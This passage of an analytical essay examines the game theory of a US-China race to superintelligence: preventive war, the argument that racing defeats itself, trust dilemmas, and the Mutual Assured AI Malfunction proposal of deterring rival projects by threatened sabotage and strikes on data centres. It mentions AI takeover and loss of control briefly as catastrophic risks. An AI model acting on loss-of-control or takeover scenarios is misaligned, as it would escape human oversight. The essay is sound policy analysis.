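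If the signal tells B nothing, B attacks when the chance that A is aggressive, multiplied by L, is greater than c. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal that might prevent this:

| Signal | When A bears the cost m | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Only if it tramples B | Can keep the peace if m is at least V |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now | Immediately, whatever it does later | Does not reveal A's type |
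| Instalment cost, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | Does not reveal A's type |
| Reducible cost, such as assets that a third party holds | Immediately, but it gets them back if it does not trample B | Can keep the peace if m is at least V |

Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals because an aggressive A has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, which would end its chance to dominate. It will therefore bear any such costs that a restrained A would bear, and B cannot tell the two apart. The other two signals can work because they reduce A's payoff from trampling. If m is at least V, even an aggressive A gains nothing by trampling.

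In the basic games, no signal leads the two types to behave differently. With tied hands, they can behave differently if an aggressive A would rather fight a war now than gain a decisive advantage and leave it unused. A might prefer war if it feared that B would later build powerful AI of its own. The penalty for trampling must then be at least V + c.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make reassurance harder. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise has to hold in a future where A is far stronger than it is today. If AI had made A much richer, it might easily afford to lose a sum that looks enormous now, and it might not care about a bad reputation if it no longer needed partners. In the game, V could be so large that no realistic penalty would match it.

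In the type shift problem, A's intentions may change. Voters can replace a restrained leader, or a leader can become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but thinks it will become aggressive with probability p before the last step. B then holds back only if p is no more than c/L, where c is the harm to B from a preventive war and L is the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be ten times as bad for B as a preventive war, B will tolerate a risk of at most 10 percent. If it would be only twice as bad, B will tolerate up to 50 percent. This limit applies only when the penalty for trampling is too small to deter an aggressive A, for example because new leaders want domination more than was expected when the penalty was set.

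These results depend on the assumption that L is larger than c, so that B would rather fight a preventive war than be dominated by A. If B expected nuclear retaliation to harm it more than A's domination would, it would not attack even if it were certain that A was aggressive. Patell and Guest also stress that real rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, which makes them easier to reassure. They suggest measures ranging from diplomacy to stronger congressional control over war.

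In their games, B can only attack or wait. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, also lets the declining state choose limited containment short of war. Containment leaves the rising state less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so its cooperation is better evidence of good intentions. In this model, such evidence can prevent a preventive war even when the power shift is large. War remains rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own.

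### Where AI strains the theory

In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states know how fast power is shifting. With AI, the two states may have very different views of the shift. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are often inaccurate. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it.

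Disagreement about the size of the shift can prevent a deal that would have kept the peace. Suppose, with δ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and q = 0.4, that the rising state expects its rival's chance of winning to fall only to 36 percent, while the rival expects it to fall to 32 percent. The rising state thinks offering 61 percent of this period's prize will be enough, but the rival needs 90 percent. The rising state would concede that much to avoid war if it knew the rival needed it, but it may dismiss the demand as a bluff. Disagreement can also keep the peace, since a state that does not believe its power is about to decline has no reason to attack.

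The basic model also treats the shift in power as something that happens to states, like faster economic growth, but a government or company chooses to build an advanced AI. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power have also come from deliberate military investments. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and rivals who know this may attack without firm evidence. A country could therefore be attacked over a harmless AI project because it could not prove the project was harmless.

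The basic model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell drops this assumption in a model of a country with two political factions. The faction in power may choose war if victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even when the country as a whole would do better with a deal. The other faction could offer the ruling faction a share of the benefits of peace, but could not be trusted to keep that promise after taking office. War would not occur in this model if each country acted as a single decision-maker.

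Private companies' role in American AI makes it even more doubtful that the United States can be treated as one player. The government might promise restraint without controlling the company that makes the breakthrough, or a company might make promises that the government later overrides. Patell and Guest still defend treating the country as one player, because the government can buy AI from companies and may become more closely involved with them, and because rivals may assume close ties anyway. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

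Finally, Fearon assumes that war settles the dispute for good. An attack on a data centre might only delay a project while its owner repairs the damage. If each period of delay is equally valuable before discounting, a delay of k periods is worth a fraction 1 − δᵏ of a permanent halt, where δ is the discount factor per period. With δ = 0.9, a two-period delay is worth 19 percent of a permanent halt, and a five-period delay 41 percent. A full-scale war therefore seems a poor choice, but a small act of sabotage might still be worthwhile because it costs much less and the attacker can repeat it.

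*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) models a state that can accept a rival's rise, go to war to stop it, or slow it down through low-level attacks, which Schram calls "hassling". The rising state does not know how good its opponent is at hassling, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking hassling or war. Schram finds that greater skill at hassling can lead to worse outcomes because of how the rising state responds to it.

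## The case that racing to superintelligence defeats itself

If a state's rise can provoke a war, that state has a self-interested reason to slow down. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used this reasoning to argue against proposals for an American crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. They granted the advocates' assumptions about how soon superintelligence might arrive and how powerful it could be, but argued that, if those assumptions are true, racing makes the United States less safe.

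### From a reason to race to a reason to attack

The case for racing depends on two premises: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. The United States would not need to come first if superintelligence gave no such advantage, and it would have no rival to race if China did not understand the technology's importance.

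Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise holds only if AI increases military power in a sudden leap. If the increase were gradual, other states could keep up with their own systems, or see that they were losing and interfere in time. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a rival that can still destroy American cities can refuse American demands.

A Chinese leader who accepted both premises would expect an American superintelligence to leave China at the mercy of the United States. A state that puts survival first would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. In Powell's terms, no peaceful offer could make up for the coming shift in power. Some advocates have given China more reason to worry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and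 perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of American dominance after the Soviet collapse. When Amodei argued in 2026 that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how China would react to an overwhelming American one.

An all-out attack on the United States would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman expect limited cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear strikes on data centres and chip factories. The attacker would be betting that the United States also wanted to avoid nuclear war. The option of using non-nuclear weapons might make an attack more likely, since they seem less likely to bring full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman call these preventive attacks "preemptive".

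The evidence that a state would do this is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That shows the reasoning comes naturally to people who have accepted the game's premises, but it is much weaker evidence of how a government would act when it had to live with the consequences.

A rival might steal the technology instead, leaving the United States without a lasting lead. Security tight enough to prevent the theft would give the rival more reason to use force. It might also make force easier, because it would probably mean concentrating the project in a few places that one attack could destroy.

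Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely. Or China might refrain from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no extra time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner and others had presented that extra time as a main benefit of leading.

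A state that avoided war would face two more dangers. It might lose control of a system that could defeat the world's militaries, especially if the system had improved too fast for safety methods to keep up. If the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would also have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end liberal democracy there.

### Why restraint could hold

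Some analysts, including Abraham and colleagues, describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race.

In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. (Their printed table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first.) The example assumes the ordering they want, so it does not show how the risk of war produces that ordering.

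*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the pro-racing view with the payoffs in the first column below. The second column subtracts 1.5, an illustrative expected loss from war, from every outcome in which somebody races.

| Outcome for one state | No risk of war | Expected cost of war: 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.5 |
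| Only the other races | 0 | −1.5 |

Without the risk of war, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to race whether the other holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The risk of war turns this into a trust dilemma, in which each does better to hold back if the other does (3 rather than 2.5) but to race if the other races (0.5 rather than −1.5).

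Any expected loss above 1 would do this, because 1 is what a state gains by racing alone instead of sharing in mutual restraint. If a war would mean a loss of 15, a 10 percent chance of it is enough, but a 5 percent chance is not. Someone who thinks war is very unlikely can therefore accept this reasoning and still see a prisoner's dilemma, unless the other dangers bring the expected loss above 1.

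The risk of losing control of an AI can change the game even when there is no risk of war, and Roussel and colleagues rely on it in their case for a moratorium. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) contains a simple version of the argument. Suppose that winning with a controllable AI is worth W, that a disaster has a payoff of −D, and that the winner loses control with probability q, which leads to disaster. If neither side builds, both get 0. A state that races alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers mutual restraint when q is greater than W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the state prefers restraint when the chance of losing control is above 10 percent.

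The cost of losing the race does not appear in this formula, because a state that races alone cannot lose. Fear of a rival's victory therefore cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does increase the trust a state needs before it will hold back.

How much trust a state needs varies widely with the numbers assumed. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With an expected war cost of 1.5 in the table above, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If that cost doubles to 3, the threshold falls to 50 percent. So even if the race is a trust dilemma, knowing this is little help in predicting whether two suspicious governments would stay out of it.

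Katzke and Futerman would build the trust through inspection, because they doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state when its survival is at stake. Inspection only has to show each side that the other is holding back, without changing what either side wants. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. This problem is especially serious when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology has spread throughout the economy, so Katzke and Futerman expect attempts to control AI as a whole to fail.

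They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, adds that the worse states expect a race to be, the more imperfect the inspection they will accept.

Superintelligence may be hard to distinguish from ordinary AI in practice. Companies build and sell the leading American systems, and each new model is both a product and a possible step towards superintelligence. A treaty would have to stop this process at some point, and the choice of that point would affect a large industry. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

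In their game, as in the older race models, no player can attack. They cite war only as a reason for lower payoffs.

### Whose survival, and how much warning

A payoff assigned to "the United States" might belong to its citizens or to its leaders, who face different dangers. Both would suffer from a nuclear war or an uncontrollable superintelligence. But the officials or executives who controlled a superintelligence might gain from the end of democratic limits on their power.

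Katzke and Futerman partly answer this objection. Their argument does not require states to put humanity first, since war and loss of control threaten the state itself. The threat to democracy is different, because a state can survive as a dictatorship. That threat gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not lower the payoff for the government that decides whether to race. If that government is ruthless, the trust dilemma depends on the dangers of war and loss of control alone. Companies further complicate the argument, since they profit from speed while everyone shares the risk of war.

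Katzke and Futerman also consider whether the leader might finish before anyone could stop it. They argue that rivals would notice a project of this size from its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. They add that capable states can probably steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, even from well-defended companies. Spies can also bribe or blackmail people on the project, and others may leak secrets out of conviction.

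These are good reasons to think that China would know of an American project, but weaker reasons to think it would know how close the project was to success. The first premise makes this a problem for the argument, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, and the more sudden the leap, the less warning a rival gets. China might have to attack on the evidence of large buildings and busy researchers, years before it could be sure that they mattered. A slower advance would give it more time, but Katzke and Futerman think a slow advance would probably not be decisive. The danger of war is greatest when progress is slow enough for a rival to notice but too fast for it to match.

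Finally, a state might understand the dangers and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds superintelligence and accepts a 10 percent risk of human extinction.

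Both figures can change. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 percent, the United States would do better to stop. It would also do better to stop if going ahead carried a separate 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, because its total risk would then be about 24 percent. But officials who think war is unlikely and inspections are worthless will still use the original figures.

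Officials show some signs of being willing to accept risk. On an online forum, Müller quotes a US Department of War memo's claim that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The quotation does not mention superintelligence, so it may reveal little about how officials would treat a risk of extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a more general warning from the 2025 proposal for deterrence by sabotage that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red.

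### If preventive war is unlikely

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that racing is against a state's own interest, but their argument depends less on war. Preventive war is one of five catastrophic risks they list, where "catastrophic" means at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. The others are a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by the people who control it, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses preventive war would still need separate reasons to dismiss the other four.

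Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma above and revise it in three steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| What the payoffs include | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Only the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pro-racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Plus the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plus doubts about decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
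| Plus the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, a state no longer gains by racing alone, and in the fourth it loses by doing so, which makes the game a trust dilemma. The first revision seems too mild because it applies the dangers only when both states race. A lone racer could also lose control of its AI, and its rival would have a particularly strong reason to attack. If these dangers lowered the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3, the game would already be a trust dilemma in the second row.

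Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state might need to be far ahead of its rivals, rather than slightly ahead, to dominate them. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing models, sabotaging the project or striking its data centres. The possibility of attack therefore makes dominance less likely and the race more dangerous. But a rival has less reason to attack if it doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, so such doubts weaken both the case for racing and the fear of preventive war.

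Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. Their payoffs suggest that it should, but they think human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case it should not. They also consider such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. A state that started racing could persuade its rival to do the same, and so create the threat it feared. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also argues that speed is not clearly good, even for a selfish competitor.

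In October 2026, Matthew Rendall and the same two authors gave several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Air or missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and the three find it hard to imagine the United States or China doing so.

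The risk of nuclear war does not rule out a preventive attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's systems. Taiwan also makes war more likely, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and an AI race would add to the existing dispute over its status.

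Rendall and colleagues still oppose racing, and most of their reasons would hold even if preventive war were impossible. The United States could lose the race. Racing could also encourage militaries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Leaders who feared, even mistakenly, that AI had made a first strike possible could be quicker to fire. Above all, haste could cause humanity to lose control of AI. They also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

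They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. American policy is inconsistent, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence counts against the claim that a race is already unavoidable, though it doesn't show what either government does in secret.

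China's apparent lack of interest also makes a Chinese attack less likely for now. Katzke and Futerman want leaders to take superintelligence more seriously so that they will agree to restraint. But persuading them of its military power before they can check on each other could give them a reason to attack.

Sharing safety research carries less of this risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not need to trust Soviet intentions to do so, because preventing unauthorised use of Soviet weapons made the United States safer too.

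## The case that threats of sabotage can hold the race in check

Katzke and Futerman saw the danger of attack as a reason for each state to hold back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggested that states use that danger deliberately. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March. They revised it in April.

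Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to disable any rival AI project that could give its owner power over everyone else. The name comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to use nuclear weapons because the other would have retaliated with its own.

### Why rivals would want to disable the project

If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, the system endangers every country. If the state keeps control, it can develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage that might follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for example by suddenly wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. With a "strategic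 monopoly", it could also neutralize their nuclear deterrent, by the means Aschenbrenner described.

Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whatever they think of its safety, because they will fear domination if they trust the builders' competence and an accident if they doubt it. But a project can also fail, or produce something useful that gives nobody a decisive advantage. A state that attacks such a project risks war for nothing, so the argument still requires rivals to believe that the project has a serious chance of success.

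MAIM is less strict than the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky proposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and to compete in using AI throughout their economies and armed forces. They reserve sabotage for projects that seek dominance. Most of all, they want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. As long as rival states can sabotage each other's projects, the threat restrains both sides, and a country that stops short of a recursion has some assurance that its rival must stop too.

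### The escalation ladder and the price of protection

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe. It starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building. The next step is covert sabotage by hackers or insiders, comparable to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. If this fails, a state can turn to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. The most severe responses are wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

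They think attacking is much easier than defending. Data centres above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and they estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual. It could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, some of which would otherwise have paid for AI chips. It would be difficult to cool an enormous underground computer and to replace its chips when better ones appeared. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could interfere during the years of construction.

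The delay may matter more than the money. If an ordinary data centre takes a year to build, an underground one would take two to four years longer, which is long enough to lose a lead of a few months. But a state could keep training AI above ground while it built the underground site, or spread the work over many smaller sites. The argument about expense and delay is strongest against a state that needs one huge facility and has a short lead.

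Better computer security could also remove the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who consider MAIM as an alternative to racing, like that it would slow both sides down instead of speeding both up, but they warn that AI-driven surveillance might eventually make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also resisted cyberattacks, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

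Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to keep the standoff steady:

- Rivals should explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They should develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that they have less need of missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
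- They should agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles.
- They should let each other inspect their facilities, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies, so that states can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services.

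Inspection matters because a state cannot time its response without knowing what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard this is to find out.

### What already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* is inconsistent about whether MAIM is already in force. The abstract says it "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, while the executive summary says the world is "already approaching" it. The introduction says it "could emerge", and an answer to a frequently asked question says it "may soon exist". In that answer, Hendrycks and colleagues also deny advocating attacks. But they advise states to prepare for them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group tied to Hendrycks's centre, urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

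The claim that MAIM already exists is partly right. The largest AI projects depend on data centres that a capable state could probably damage. But deterrence also requires the builders to expect an attack and change their plans because of it, and the evidence that they do is poor. Hendrycks and colleagues write that several companies are already trying to build superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja add that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. Companies that feared sabotage would be unlikely to announce such plans so freely. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

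Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the forecast from the advice. He calls them "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM, and breaks the forecast into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
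| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that the forecast comes true. They are one analyst's judgements, and he notes that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

Critics had warned that MAIM could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM only makes them more manageable. Agreed rules and warnings would probably help if states would turn to sabotage anyway, but if they would not, preparing and announcing sabotage could itself create the danger. On Delaney's figures, the chance that China would both see the threat and act on it effectively is 42 percent, so it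 is far from certain that there would be a conflict to manage.

Even a correct forecast would not settle what governments should do. Delaney compares a world in which MAIM leads to a long joint slowdown with one in which the United States races ahead unopposed. The slowdown gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but also means sharing the future with China and accepting some risk of nuclear war. Whether that risk is acceptable may depend on how hard one thinks it is to make AI safe without a long pause, and on how much one fears nuclear war.

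A government that wants MAIM to work should build its data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see its projects and have less need to use missiles. A government that prefers to race should instead harden its data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack on them.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name suggests a closer resemblance to MAD than the scheme has.

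| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatened action would destroy | Cities and much of the population | An AI project, and perhaps the data centres it uses |
| When a state carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What triggers it | An attack that is hard to mistake | A judgement that the project has become too dangerous |
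| What it achieves | Punishment, too late to save the victims | A delay or an end to the danger |
| Whether the state that strikes first also suffers | Yes, almost certainly | Only if the other side retaliates |

A state could lose everything in a nuclear war, but its loss under MAIM is much smaller, since sabotage might only return it to where it would have been without the project. Rehman and colleagues object that the threat of sabotage may not deter, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it.

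A threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Once an enemy's missiles have landed, firing back cannot save the cities they hit, so Cold War strategists had to worry about whether a leader would really do it. A state that sabotages a dangerous project acts earlier, while it still has something to gain. It also does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, though it must reach the project in time, because the threat may be worthless once the project succeeds.

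Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this difference in their reply. They describe MAD as retaliation and MAIM as "preemption", in the loose sense that covers preventive attack, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They therefore think critics who complain that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation are applying the wrong standard. *Superintelligence Strategy* gave grounds for the complaint, though, by warning would-be monopolists of a "retaliatory response" in its conclusion.

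Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it, because the project suffers either way. This is true if the builder knows that sabotage is likely. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings, and a builder who mistakes an attack for a software fault may fix it and carry on. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning therefore has to give up some secrecy.

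The comparison between MAIM and MAD is weakest on retaliation. Fear of retaliation supports MAD by restraining the state that might strike first, but it undermines MAIM because the state that strikes first is the one enforcing the rules. A nuclear-armed country could race to superintelligence and warn that it would treat any strike on its data centres as an act of war. Its nuclear deterrent would then protect its AI project. Covert sabotage carries less risk of retaliation, so MAIM depends heavily on the lower steps of the escalation ladder.

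The threat may also be weaker against some states than others, because a state with no advanced AI project of its own loses little if its rivals retaliate in kind. Delaney suggests that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete, may have more reason than China to attack American projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

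### Is the prize too large for deterrence?

The day after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, one critic argued that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Under MAD, each side does best not to attack as long as the other doesn't. The critic argued that under MAIM, superintelligence offers a possibly infinite reward, while sabotage is uncertain and may only cause a delay. The critic concluded that a state always does better to pursue superintelligence than to develop AI cautiously, and that attacking a rival also becomes more attractive than cooperating, a problem the critic called the "jackpot jinx".

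The objection contains a game-theoretic error. If racing were always the best choice, both sides racing would be a Nash equilibrium. The objection should instead be that mutual restraint would not be one. The contrast with MAD is also too sharp. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that, under a few assumptions, the decision to use nuclear weapons is a trust dilemma with two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which neither does, so nuclear deterrence does not guarantee restraint either.

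The critic's argument depends mainly on the assumption that the reward for winning is infinite. But a state that valued victory infinitely would accept any chance of it, however small, so even certain nuclear retaliation would not deter it if it had one chance in a million of surviving and winning. Leaders do not behave this way, so it is more useful to ask how reliable sabotage must be to deter a state when the prize is large but finite.

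Suppose a state that bids for superintelligence gains V if nobody stops it and loses k if rivals do, both measured against holding back. If rivals stop the bid with probability r, its expected value is (1 − r)V − rk, so the state does better to hold back when r is greater than V/(V + k).

| Value of success, V | Chance of being stopped needed to deter if failure costs 1 | If failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
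| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% |

So restraint can be an equilibrium, but a larger prize requires either more reliable sabotage or a larger loss from failure. If failure brings no loss, as Rehman and colleagues' objection implies, even a 99 percent chance of sabotage will not deter racing. In practice, failure would waste a great deal of money and might bring further punishment.

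Detection and sabotage both have to work. If rivals notice 95 percent of bids and stop 95 percent of those they notice, they stop only about 90 percent of all bids. That is just short of the 91 percent needed to deter a bid when the gain from success is ten times the loss from failure.

The rivals must also be willing to act. As in Patell and Guest's games, they will attack only if they expect the attack to prevent more harm than it causes, including harm from any retaliation. Unreliable sabotage prevents less harm, so it also makes the threat harder to believe.

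The risk of losing control of a superintelligence makes deterrence easier, even when that risk alone would not make a state hold back. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, a disaster is worth −90, and being stopped is worth −1. A 5 percent risk of disaster then halves the value of a successful bid from 10 to 5, and the chance of being stopped needed to deter the state falls from 91 to 83 percent. The critic acknowledged that superintelligence might kill everyone, but still assigned the successful racer an infinite reward.

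The jackpot objection therefore does not prove that MAIM cannot work, but it does identify a serious weakness. Leaders who see a huge prize and little risk of losing control will be hard to deter with sabotage that often fails. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, likewise argues that the possible gain from breaking any agreement on superintelligence is so large that agreements look unstable. He proposes a public understanding that a violator should lose more than it gained. Other states might be too weak to impose that penalty after the violator had won, so Manheim hopes a future superintelligence would also use the understanding as a guide to putting the violation right. This could reduce the prize, but only if the violator had not already built its AI to ignore such an understanding.

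Hendrycks and Khoja reply to doubts about deterrence by lowering the standard of success. They argue that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods to avoid provoking the worst attacks. If it ignored every warning and fortified its project, other states would know its intentions and could justify a stronger response. MAIM would then slow the race and make it easier to see, but would not prevent it. It could also lead to an unplanned confrontation, because a stronger response to a fortified project would have to come from near the top of the escalation ladder.

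### Threats as a route to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as temporary. They want it to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

Governments have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres. The threat of sabotage could give them one, because rivals are less likely to sabotage a project that a state can show is harmless. Inspectors would make violations of an agreement easier to detect, and the ability to disable a project would make the agreement enforceable. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating.

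Threats of sabotage address part of the commitment problem. Rivals would still be strong enough to enforce a promise not to start an intelligence recursion, unlike a promise about how to use a decisive advantage. They would lose that ability if the leader's defences improved faster than their means of attack, which better AI might cause. An agreement would therefore have to limit defences as well as AI research.

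States would also be negotiating under threat, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence may have to push reluctant ones into an agreement. The American government would give up its lead in exchange for safety from attacks it might consider unlikely, and a Chinese government that believed it could catch up might not want an agreement that kept it behind. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China limited its own AI at the same time. He expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while continuing its own.

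In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how the standoff might end. As countries grew richer from ordinary AI, their relations could improve enough for them to begin a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. The proposal would therefore postpone superintelligence rather than rule it out. Delaney warns that the standoff would have to last years or decades for this to happen, and that without sound verification each side would feel pressure to break out first.

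### The conditions for a stable standoff

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found, examine a broader version of the idea in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In the regime they call "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI at a low level by threatening to interfere with each other's development, with or without an agreement. This is one of four futures they discuss. The others are an American national project to dominate AI, continued private development with light regulation, and a coordinated worldwide halt.

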